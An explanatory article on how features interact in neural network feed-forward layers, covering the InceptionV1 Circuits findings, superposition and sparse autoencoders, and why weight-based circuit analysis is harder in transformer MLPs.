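# How features interact in feed-forward layers: from convolutional networks to transformer MLPs

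## What it means for two features to interact

A feed-forward layer, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), is a component of a neural network that takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. In a trained network, combinations of these numbers can track properties of the input, such as whether a picture contains a wheel or whether a sentence is in French. Interpretability researchers call these properties features, and much of their work is finding out which features a layer uses to build which others, and by what rule. They usually describe this as studying how features interact, which can mean either how strongly one feature is linked to another or how two features combine when both feed the same target. The most complete account read directly from trained weights is of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and it deals mostly with links.

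### The layer and its place in a network

In its basic form the layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the input vector, W_in and W_out are matrices of weights, b_in and b_out are vectors of constants called biases, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Training sets the weights and biases. Each number on which σ acts is a neuron. Row k of W_in holds the input weights w_k of neuron k, so the neuron first computes w_k · x + b_k and then outputs σ of the result. Column k of W_out determines what that output adds to the output of the layer. Without σ, the two matrices would collapse into one and the layer could only add and rescale.

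The simplest common choice of σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. GELU is a smooth version of ReLU that multiplies a number z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In gated variants such as SwiGLU, which the language model Llama 3 uses, each neuron has two rows of input weights. The neuron computes one number from each row, applies a smooth nonlinearity to one of them, and multiplies the result by the other.

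A convolutional layer, the standard component of image classifiers like InceptionV1, applies the same weights to a small window at every position of an image. Each kind of neuron therefore has one copy per position, and the link between two kinds of neuron is a small grid of weights, with one weight for each relative position. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that introduced the InceptionV1 work, interprets a positive weight to mean that the earlier neuron excites the later one at that offset, and a negative weight to mean that it inhibits it.

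Transformers, the networks behind current language models, handle text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each. This running vector is the residual stream. If h is its value on entering a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP processes each position separately with the same weights, much like a convolution with a window one position wide. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that because components add their outputs to the residual stream, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. A neuron in a late MLP therefore takes input from all the layers before it.

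### Features, circuits and connections

Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, and claim that the features of a network correspond to directions, meaning linear combinations of the neurons in a layer. On this picture the vector x is approximately a sum,

x ≈ a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + …

in which d_i is the direction of feature i and a_i is its strength on the given input. A single neuron is the special case of a direction that lies along one axis. A circuit is a set of features together with the weighted links between them. Barez and colleagues ask more of a feature. In their definition, changing its activation must also change the model's behaviour in the expected way. They treat the linear picture as an approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have found representations that spread over several interacting subspaces or depend on nonlinear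 transformations.

The connection from a feature with direction d to neuron k is the dot product w_k · d, where w_k is the vector of the neuron's input weights. If d is (0.6, 0.8) and w_k is (2, −1), the connection is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the feature at strength 3 raises the neuron's input by 1.2. If the downstream unit is a weighted combination of neurons, the connection is the same weighted combination of their dot products.

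Connections simply add. Before the nonlinearity, the value at neuron k is

a_1 (w_k · d_1) + a_2 (w_k · d_2) + … + b_k

and anything beyond addition happens in σ.

### Non-additive interactions

The second meaning of "interact" comes from statistics. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017) say that two inputs to a function have a non-additive interaction if the function cannot be written as the sum of two functions, one that doesn't depend on the first input and one that doesn't depend on the second. They prove that in a feed-forward network, such an interaction requires a neuron that both inputs can reach along nonzero weights. But they note that almost every pair of inputs meets this condition, because the weights of a trained network are generally nonzero. We therefore need to measure how much two features interact.

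For two features that are each either on (1) or off (0), with everything else held fixed, the usual measure is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

where f(1,0) is the response with the first feature on and the second off. It compares the effect of switching on the first feature when the second is already on, f(1,1) − f(0,1), with the effect of the same switch when the second is off, f(1,0) − f(0,0). If the two effects are equal, the result is zero. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, give it a geometric reading. Plot the four responses as heights above the corners of a rectangle, and the measure is zero exactly when a flat plane passes through all four points. Game theorists know the quantity as a discrete derivative, and *Faith-Shap* (2022) takes its sign as the sign of the interaction.

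Three small ReLU neurons show how the measure relates to the connections:

| x1 | x2 | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Interaction | | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes the logical AND of its inputs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) builds its theory on this identity. The neuron ReLU(x1 + x2) also has a weight of 1 from each feature and differs only in its bias, but it computes a plain sum, with no interaction. The connection weights alone therefore don't determine how two features combine.

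Because ReLU is convex, any interaction between two features at a ReLU neuron is positive if their connections to the neuron have the same sign, and negative if the signs are opposite. Whether the features interact at all, and how strongly, depends on where the bias and the other inputs have placed the neuron relative to its threshold.

Those other inputs matter as much as the bias. In ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3), x1 and x2 add while x3 is off. When x3 is on, it acts as a bias of −1, and x1 and x2 form an AND. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes that two inputs may behave additively in isolation and still interact in the presence of a third. The range of the inputs matters too. The 2020 paper by Tsang and colleagues gives ReLU(x1 + x2) as an example of a function that creates an interaction, which is correct over all real numbers. If x2 can drop to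 −1, it can cancel x1, and the effects no longer add. The zero in the table holds because 0 and 1 are never negative. Researchers who measure interactions in trained models therefore have to choose what values the two features take and what else is active, and the measurement means little unless they state both.

Papers define interaction differently. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) computes a feature's effect on an MLP neuron as above, by multiplying W_in with the feature's direction, but then counts the weighted contribution of every feature except the largest as interaction. By this measure, two features can interact at a neuron even if their effects only add. The paper also reports that in a small language model that writes stories, the largest feature accounted on average for only 30% of the total absolute input that features supplied to a neuron.

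An AND also does not need its own neuron. Given m features that are on or off, computing the AND of every pair with one neuron per pair takes m(m − 1)/2 neurons. Hänni and colleagues construct a far smaller layer, in which no neuron computes the AND of a single pair. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active when at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both members of a pair recovers the AND of that pair. If only a few features are on at a time, features outside the pair contribute little to the average, and for a fixed error the number of neurons grows only as a power of the logarithm of m. The same work proves that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already allows a linear readout of all the pairwise ANDs, again for sparse inputs. Being able to read an AND off a trained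 layer is therefore weak evidence that training put it there.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The constructed layer has a counterpart in real networks. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked that it responds to each of these separately, and not to some quality that cars and cats share, by generating images that strongly excite the neuron.

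Weights are hard to interpret when neurons have several meanings. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered separately. The weight may be large because only one pair of meanings belongs together, but the other 24 pairs get the same weight. We can't tell from the weight alone which pair matters.

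Olah and colleagues attributed some of these neurons to what they named superposition. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects almost nothing but cars, yet the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They suggested that this saves neurons. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it has exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. A later layer can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as they seldom appear together.

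*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case. Two independent features, each on with probability p, share a single number h, which is the first feature minus the second. ReLU(h) returns the first feature and ReLU(−h) returns the second. Both are right except when the two features are on together, which happens with probability p² and is therefore rare when the features are sparse. If each feature is on 1% of the time, this nonlinear readout recovers about 99% of the variance of each. The best linear readout recovers half of the variance, however rare the features are.

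Features interfere when their directions overlap, because a readout along one direction also picks up part of every feature that overlaps with it. Some overlap is unavoidable once features outnumber dimensions. By a classical bound that Shi and colleagues quote, if a layer stores 1,000 features as unit vectors in 100 dimensions, at least one pair must have a dot product of about 0.095 or more in absolute value. A neuron whose input weights point along one feature will also have small connections to all the features that overlap with that feature, whether or not they are related to the neuron's function.

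A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. For example, two features can lie at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the features do not overlap. Shi and colleagues therefore leave neuron behaviour out of their definition of superposition, which requires that feature directions overlap and that one decoder can still recover the features. Barez and colleagues consider superposition in large language models still a hypothesis. Neurons in these models are polysemantic, but polysemanticity can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features.

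If features are directions that the neurons do not reveal, researchers need another way to find them. They usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much simpler network, on the model's activations. The SAE maps an activation vector h to a longer vector z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), often many times as long, and then approximates h as W_dec z. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and pushes most entries of z to zero on any given input, so a weighted sum of a few columns of W_dec approximates each activation. Those columns serve as the feature directions and can replace d in the formula for a connection. A related network, the transcoder, learns to predict an MLP's output from its input and can stand in for that layer. Many SAE features have clearer meanings than individual neurons do, and intervening on some of them changes a model's behaviour in the expected way. It is a further claim that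 the model computes with these features, and good evaluation scores do not establish it. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

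## How interactions were read off the weights of InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that sorts photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories such as breeds of dog. Between March 2020 and 2021, a team at OpenAI and several outside collaborators published the Circuits thread, a series of articles about the network's inner workings, in the online journal Distill. Each neuron in InceptionV1 applies ReLU to a weighted sum of earlier neurons' outputs, so a researcher who knows what two connected neurons detect should be able to interpret the weight between them. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divided the task into two steps, first understanding every neuron correctly and then understanding the weights that connect them.

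Few people had tried to interpret weights beyond the first layer of a network. First-layer weights connect to the red, green and blue values of pixels, so anyone can display them as small images, but a weight between hidden layers connects two neurons of unknown meaning. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Visualizing Weights* that, to the best of their knowledge, the Circuits thread was the first work to map weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

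### From named neurons to readable weights

The team named neurons mainly by two methods, feature visualization and dataset examples. In feature visualization, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the method gives causal evidence. To check whether a neuron had a second meaning, they also generated batches of images optimised to activate it while differing from one another. Because an optimised image may resemble nothing in real photographs, they also collected dataset examples, the ImageNet crops that activated the neuron most.

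Each method compensates for a weakness of the other. For example, neuron 409 in layer 4b responds most strongly to photographs of dog heads, but so would a snout detector with a wide field of view or a detector for a fur texture found only on heads. Feature visualization produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as on a head, which favours the dog-head reading. The generated image then represents the neuron in the thread's diagrams, much like the names a programmer gives to variables when reverse-engineering a compiled program.

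The weights between two convolutional layers form an array W[x, y, i, k], where x and y give the relative position, i is the earlier neuron and k is the later one. For each pair of neurons i and k, the weights form a small grid that can be drawn with one colour for excitation and another for inhibition. A neuron has far too many inputs to inspect every grid, so the researchers usually took the earlier neurons with the largest weights and drew their grids side by side.

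Another slice of the array fixes the later neuron and one position, leaving one weight for each earlier neuron. Feature visualization works on any weighted combination of neurons, so it can turn these weights into an image too. For a car neuron, the images at the upper positions show car windows and those at the lower positions show wheels. The method gives a quick overview, but it fails where the neuron responds to several unrelated features at the same position.

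Many grids repeat the same few patterns, and non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) can extract them. It approximates the weights as

W[x, y, i, k] ≈ S_1[x, y, k] C_1[i] + S_2[x, y, k] C_2[i] + …

Each C assigns a non-negative amount to every earlier neuron, defining a group of neurons that act together. Each S is the spatial pattern in which that group feeds neuron k. The factorization is a one-sided version of NMF, which lets S take negative values so that a group can excite in some places and inhibit in others. A few groups often explain most of the variation in the weights. But a group can mix several meanings, and ReLU acts on individual neurons rather than groups. Different downstream neurons also yield different groups, so a researcher has to translate the groups back into neurons to see how the parts of the network fit together.

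The design of InceptionV1 adds a complication. Many of its layers contain a bottleneck, a 1×1 convolution that reduces the input to a small number of channels before a larger convolution processes it. So much information passes through the bottleneck neurons that they are often polysemantic. The team skipped over them by multiplying the two sets of weights:

W_expanded[x, y, i, k] = Σ_j W_2[x, y, j, k] W_1[j, i]

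Here j runs over the bottleneck neurons. The products, which the team called expanded weights, ignore the ReLU at the bottleneck. The team computed them by removing each nonlinear operation, or replacing it with the closest linear one, and then taking gradients through the model. The same method works across several layers.

Expanded weights can show a simple rule that is hard to see in the direct weights. Neuron 208 in layer mixed3b responds to a patch that is black and white at its centre. Its strongest inputs come from five neurons in the previous layer, mixed3a, that detect black and white on one side and colour on the other. The five grids of weights are hard to interpret together, but the expanded weights from conv2d2, one layer further back, show their combined effect: colour at the centre inhibits the neuron.

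### The curve circuit

The thread's most detailed case is a family of ten neurons in mixed3b that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each tuned to a different orientation. They respond somewhat more if the two sides of the curve differ in colour, or if short lines cross the boundary at right angles. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in mixed3a.

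A 5×5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation. The large positive weights trace the shape of the curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. A short arc of similar orientation can lie tangent to a long arc at each point along it, and the later neuron adds up the evidence for such short arcs along its path. An early detector of the opposite orientation has negative weights along the same path, so a curve that bends the other way lowers the sum. If the two detectors' orientations are close but not equal, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two line up better.

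The same pattern recurs all the way around the circle. If we rotate the preferred orientation of both neurons, the grid of weights between them rotates as well. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, call this equivariance and express it as

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where T replaces a feature by its transformed copy. The equation holds approximately, and it saves a great deal of work, because an explanation of one pair of curve detectors carries over to the rest of the family. Rotation is only one of the transformations they found. Among neurons that detect a colour surrounded by its opposite, each excites the neuron for the same hue in the next layer, inhibits those for slightly different hues, and has weights near zero to the rest. The article does choose its examples for clarity. The four curve detectors in its main diagram have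 unusually clean weights and sit exactly 90 degrees apart.

When the thread began, researchers disagreed about whether such neurons detect curves at all. Some held that image classifiers respond mostly to texture, or that apparently meaningful neurons had misled earlier work. Olah and colleagues answered in *Zoom In* with seven arguments, which they intended as a general toolkit for testing claims about a feature:

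1. Feature visualization: images optimised to activate the neurons reliably contain curves.
2. Dataset examples: photographs that activate a neuron strongly contain curves in its preferred orientation, and those that activate it moderately tend to contain less perfect or slightly rotated ones.
3. Synthetic examples: the neurons respond as expected to drawn curves of varied orientation, curvature and background, and don't respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
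4. Joint tuning: as a researcher rotates a photograph that activates one neuron, its response fades and that of the neuron for the next orientation rises.
5. Implementation: the weights into the neurons amount to an algorithm for detecting curves, with no sign of an alternative cause of activation.
6. Use: the neurons feed detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, in the way one would expect.
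7. Reimplementation: a network with weights set by hand to follow the same algorithm behaves much like the original.

Together these are strong evidence that curves activate the neurons, but weaker evidence that nothing else does. Neuron 379, which the team studied most closely, is active about 11% of the time, mostly at a low level. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 image crops by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. Curves dominated the crops with strong activations, but such activations are rare. When each activation level was weighted by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and closer inspection revealed faint curves that the labeller had missed. Olah and colleagues still allowed for a secondary trigger that is rare or weak. The neurons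 are also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve can move the activation by several standard deviations.

The reimplementation is the most demanding of the seven tests because it requires an explanation precise enough to set the weights. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team built an artificial network from the core ideas of the learned algorithm, without any training. As Olah explained in his talk, a small Python program filled in all the weights of this network, which has hundreds of neurons in five layers and builds up from edges and lines to curves. The team then showed drawn curves to both the artificial network and InceptionV1. Across a range of radii and orientations, the artificial neurons' responses approximated those of the neurons in InceptionV1.

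An approximate match shows that the core ideas are enough to produce most of this behaviour, but the trained weights may contain more. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights into the curve detectors, so no one can deliberately write them into a program. Drawn curves are also a favourable test because they vary only in the properties that the explanation covers. Photographs contain texture, clutter and partial shapes, where the unexplained weights may matter more.

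Later work showed that the family was incomplete. The ten neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations, which the team had partly attributed to other neurons that respond to two orientations at once. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the early layers and found more curve detectors, which fill in gaps but are not apparent from examining individual neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. Curve detectors had been the best example of features that line up with neurons, but a diagram of weights between named neurons omits every connection to the features Gorton found.

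### Dog heads and cars

Higher in the network, two mirrored pathways process dog heads over three layers, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. At each step, the neurons in one pathway inhibit their counterparts in the other. Neurons in a later layer have positive weights from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern unioning over cases. It surprised them because the network could have reached a similar result more crudely, by responding to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. They noted that more direct paths to the later head detectors also exist.

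The inhibition makes the combined circuit behave somewhat like an exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two conditions holds. A stripped-down version with all weights at 1 or −1 shows why. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head:

left = ReLU(L − R)

right = ReLU(R − L)

head = left + right

The output is 1 if only L or only R is on, and 0 if both are on, because they cancel. The previous section's measure for on-off features gives an interaction between L and R of 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. In the real network, the inhibition is partial and depends on position.

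The spatial detail of the weights supports the interpretation. Neurons that detect a head together with a neck receive excitation from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. At the union step, the regions of excitation for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts converge on the same point. Olah also reported that when the team removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that face right. This is good evidence that the orientation-specific pathway affects the final classification, but it does not test the finer claims about mutual inhibition.

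Other circuits carry out simpler logic. One neuron in mixed3a detects the absence of colour. Almost all of its large weights are negative, and these come from neurons that each detect some colour. It stays active only if none of them is on, so it roughly computes NOT (colour 1 OR colour 2 OR …). Two colours interact at this neuron even though both inhibit it, because one colour can silence it alone, and adding the other then has no further effect.

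The car neuron from the previous section's example of superposition has an equally clear circuit. It sits in layer mixed4c, where window detectors excite it at the top of its field of view and wheel detectors excite it at the bottom. The weights become harder to interpret in the next layer, where dog neurons also carry the car feature. A researcher who had labelled those neurons only from their strongest responses would find a positive weight from "car" to "dog" and might conclude that cars count as evidence for dogs.

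The network had a neuron for cars before it mixed the car feature with others, which suggests that the mixture isn't just a failure to tell cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues infer that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". The circuit supports this better than it supports their idea that mixing saves neurons, because the weights show that the mixing happens but not what the network gains from it.

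### High-low frequency detectors and the failure of expanded weights

To find out whether the method works on unexpected features as well as predictable ones like curves, dogs and cars, the team studied fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. *Zoom In* describes them as one of several heuristics for finding the edges of objects, since a sharp object often stands in front of a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) lists examples such as the lattice of a microphone, the tiny head feathers of a hummingbird, and the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen. The music player shows that the neurons also respond to a change in texture within one object. Tests with synthetic patterns confirmed that each neuron prefers a limited range of orientations and that together they cover the full circle.

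The weights show that the network builds these oriented detectors from earlier neurons that detect fine or smooth texture regardless of angle, rather than from neurons that already detect a contrast in texture at some angle. It places the fine-texture and smooth-texture neurons on opposite sides. Most of the inputs to neuron 110, for example, either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. The same two clusters of earlier neurons feed all the other detectors in the family, in rotated arrangements.

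NMF recovers the two clusters from the weights. Feature visualization produces a finely textured image for one cluster and a smooth image for the other. To make sure that the clusters detected frequency in general and not particular patterns, the team measured their responses to synthetic textures. One cluster responded to high frequencies and the other to low, and neither depended much on the angle of the texture. The team also found similar clusters in networks without InceptionV1's bottleneck before mixed3a. They checked this because the bottleneck resembles a factorization and might have made the clusters unusually crisp. One earlier neuron did not fit neatly into the two clusters because it already detects a contrast in texture, but its weights suggest that it contributes mainly as a high-frequency detector.

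In the next layer, the high-low frequency detectors mostly help to find the boundaries between objects. Of the twenty neurons there with the strongest overall connections to these detectors, eight help detect some kind of boundary. They combine this cue with edges and colour contrasts, and their response is largely the same whichever side has the fine detail. Neuron 345 in mixed3b, for instance, responds to vertical boundaries, and it has similar weights from detectors of "fine on the left, smooth on the right" and detectors of the reverse.

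This indifference causes expanded weights to fail. Let h_L and h_R be the amounts of fine texture on the left and the right, and simplify the circuit as before:

A = ReLU(h_L − h_R)

B = ReLU(h_R − h_L)

boundary = A + B

The expanded weight from h_L to the boundary detector sums the two paths, 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, and the weight from h_R is also 0. Yet fine texture on the left alone produces an output of 1. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in the trained network. A neuron in conv2d2 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed neuron 345, but its expanded weights to neuron 345 cancel out. Fine texture excites or inhibits the boundary detector depending on what is on the other side, and multiplying the weights averages out the two effects.

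The boundary sketch has the same form as the one for dog heads, and expanded weights will understate the links in any circuit that first separates opposite cases and then unites them. They keep the additive part of a computation and drop the interactions, but in these circuits the output depends mostly on the interactions. Basic NMF has a related problem because it places both directions of contrast in one group. Voss and colleagues proposed replacing the single number with a measure that depends on context, but left this for future work. A researcher could compute the largest gradient that one neuron can have with respect to another, take the gradient on a particular image, or factor the gradients over many images to find the main cases.

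### What the thread established

For a few families of neurons in the early layers, the team could explain a neuron's response from its weights and check the explanation in several independent ways. This work was slow, and the curve detectors took months instead of the week the team had expected. In 2020 Olah estimated that they understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. The five layers the team counted as early vision contain 1,056 neurons, so the estimate implies that they understood about a quarter of the neurons in later layers. These figures are the researchers' own judgement, and some early neurons received only a few minutes of attention. Olah also said that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and he proposed fully explaining one as a challenge for the field.

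Even a neuron that is considered understood has inputs that nobody examined. Voss and colleagues describe a long tail of small weights that at some point becomes impractical to inspect. They did not know how much of the computation takes place there, and thought that polysemantic neurons might hide an important part of it. A small weight can matter if its input is often strongly active, and many small weights can add up. Listing the largest weights is therefore a reasonable place to start, but it does not show how much the omitted weights contribute.

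Another way to select connections is by their effect on a neuron's response to a chosen set of images. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) removes connections from a network to find smaller circuits that preserve this response. The paper applies the method to a neuron that detects concentric circles, using drawn 90-degree arcs that vary in radius and angle. Arcs at different angles relied on separable subcircuits with distinct weights, while arcs of different sizes at the same angle shared a subcircuit. This fits the thread's account of how networks build complex shapes from simpler curves. A second test used right-angled corners, which partly match an arc because they are tangent to it at its ends. Inhibition persisted across sizes, and different angles again had separable circuits. Because the method relies on images chosen in advance, the circuit it finds explains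 the neuron's behaviour on those images and may miss what the neuron does on others.

The thread's boldest claim was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and some low-level features in models trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet. Finding similar neurons is not enough to establish the claim, because two features can be highly correlated and still differ, like a detector for fur and a detector for a dog's body. The later article on high-low frequency detectors gave firmer evidence for that one family of features. It found counterparts in three other architectures, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network, and NMF on the weights of three other networks again produced one high-frequency and one low-frequency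 group.

*Branch Specialization* reports that related features tend to gather in the same branch in a wide range of models with parallel branches. In the first layer of AlexNet, for example, detectors for black-and-white edges form on one branch and detectors for broad areas of colour on the other. Olah and colleagues trained a model in which they forced half the neurons to have 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly but still learned counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) studied invariance to size, a related symmetry, in a convolutional network with a residual stream.

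These findings make it plausible that vision networks share many low-level features and, for the high-low frequency detectors, one step of the computation behind them. They are much weaker evidence that networks share circuits as long as the one for dog heads. Olah and colleagues wrote that to show an entire circuit recurs, researchers would have to find the same features over several layers in several models, and then the same structure in the weights between those features.

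## Why the same procedure fails on a transformer

To read interactions from InceptionV1, the Circuits team named its neurons, drew the weights between them, applied one explanation to a whole family of rotated copies, multiplied weights together to skip layers that were hard to interpret, and tested the result. Each step relied on something that a transformer trained on text lacks or has only in part. Researchers have found substitutes for much of what is missing. The most serious problem is the lack of neurons with one main meaning, which makes the nonlinearity much harder to deal with.

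### Naming the units

Feature visualization changes an image a little at a time, which works because an image with slightly different pixel values is still a valid image. Text consists of discrete tokens, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "car". The same procedure therefore tends to end at input vectors that match no text and can't be viewed as an image.

People who study language models therefore depend more on dataset examples, the passages that activate a unit most. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, cautions that such examples show only a correlation and that people can find plausible patterns even for arbitrarily chosen directions. In work on the language model BERT, annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. In InceptionV1, images generated from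 noise offered a separate check on such errors, though the review also cites evidence that natural examples may explain a neuron better than generated images do.

Text has the advantage that words describe its features well. *Zoom In* could show a picture of a curve, but many visual features have no short name. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that vision models are harder to interpret than language models, partly because the images that activate a feature often share a clear pattern that is difficult to put into words.

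A researcher can get a rough substitute for a picture of first-layer weights by multiplying a neuron's input weights by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, then ranking the tokens by how much they excite the neuron. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this calculation for a one-layer transformer. In deeper networks this ranking is less informative, because it leaves out everything that earlier layers have computed.

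Naming a neuron is useful only if it has one main meaning. Elhage and colleagues, a team at the AI company Anthropic led by Olah, had reasons to expect this of transformer neurons. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which should encourage features to line up with neurons. There should also be less pressure to pack several features into one neuron, because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and information can bypass the layer. But the team found it much harder to form hypotheses about these neurons than about attention. The exception was about 5% of the way through the network, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. InceptionV1 had polysemantic neurons too, but enough of its neurons had one main meaning that researchers could start with those.

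### Looking at the weights

The weights between two convolutional neurons form a grid laid out like the image. Voss and colleagues point out in *Visualizing Weights* that compressing the earlier layer's channels to three lets one show all of a neuron's input weights in a single colour picture, which makes it quick to see whether training has produced any spatial structure.

In a transformer, a row of W_in is just a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the residual stream, and the individual numbers have no meaning. If R is a rotation matrix, then

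(W_in Rᵀ)(R x) = W_in x

so rotating the stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it changes all the numbers but leaves the model's behaviour the same. A row becomes interpretable only after multiplication by something with a known meaning, such as a feature's direction or the output weights of an earlier neuron. Elhage and colleagues call the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights virtual weights.

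Attention restores part of the missing layout. An attention head is a component that copies information from some positions to others. In a one-layer transformer, leaving out biases and normalisation, the input to the MLP neurons at position t is

W_in x_t + Σ_h Σ_s A_h[t, s] W_in W_h x_s

where x_s is the embedding of the token at position s, A_h[t, s] is the amount of attention that head h pays from t to s, and W_h is the matrix that the head applies to what it copies. Where a convolutional neuron has one weight from each earlier feature for each relative position, this neuron has one for each head, plus one for the token's own position. If every head always attended to a fixed offset, such as the previous token, the formula would describe an ordinary convolution.

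An attention head may attend to the previous verb, wherever it is in the sentence. Anyone can see a curve in a 5×5 grid of weights, but a list of weights indexed by head only makes sense to someone who already knows what each head attends to. Sharkey and colleagues note that heads can also be polysemantic.

Two of the thread's labour-saving methods also become much less useful. Non-negative matrix factorization sorted weights into a few groups, but dimensionality reduction of this kind cannot find more directions than a layer has dimensions, which superposition would require. Symmetry let the team explain ten curve detectors with the effort of explaining one, because pictures contain rotated copies of the same shapes. Text has no obvious equivalent. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, describes preliminary features in large models that respond to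 the same concept in many languages. Where that happens, the model has one shared feature instead of parallel circuits for each language, so there are no copies to which an explanation could carry over.

### Following connections across layers

In most layers of InceptionV1, a neuron's direct inputs all come from the previous layer. In a transformer, each MLP reads from a residual stream that every earlier MLP can write to. A transformer with 50 MLP layers therefore has 1,225 pairs of MLPs in which the earlier one can directly affect the later one, and only 49 of those pairs are neighbours. The neurons also have to share the stream's dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through such a network, there are about 100 neurons in earlier layers and another 100 in later layers for each dimension of the stream.

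Virtual weights skip over the residual stream much as expanded weights skipped over the bottlenecks of InceptionV1. Expanded weights ignored a ReLU, but the residual stream only adds, so multiplying the weights is exact apart from normalisation. This makes the transformer easier to analyse in one respect, but nearly every pair of neurons gets a nonzero virtual weight, whether or not the model uses it.

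A direct connection may also be misleading if another component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which suggests that they delete information from the residual stream. A neuron in layer 30 can have a large virtual weight from layer 3 even though a neuron in layer 10 has removed most of the signal.

Layer normalisation makes the sizes of connections depend on the input. It subtracts the mean of the vector, divides by its standard deviation, and then scales and shifts the result by learned constants. Every step except the division is fixed and can be absorbed into W_in. The division multiplies all connections into the layer at a given position by the same input-dependent factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. A strong feature anywhere in the stream increases the divisor, which weakens the effect of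 all the others. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, avoids this because it uses fixed statistics after training.

Gated layers make even the sign of a connection ambiguous. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, write the output of a gated neuron as

(w · x) σ(v · x)

so a feature with direction d has two connections to it, w · d and v · d. Suppose v · x is positive and a feature raises only this second factor. The feature then increases the neuron's output if w · x is positive, and pushes it further below zero if w · x is negative. We can no longer call the feature excitatory or inhibitory without knowing what else is active.

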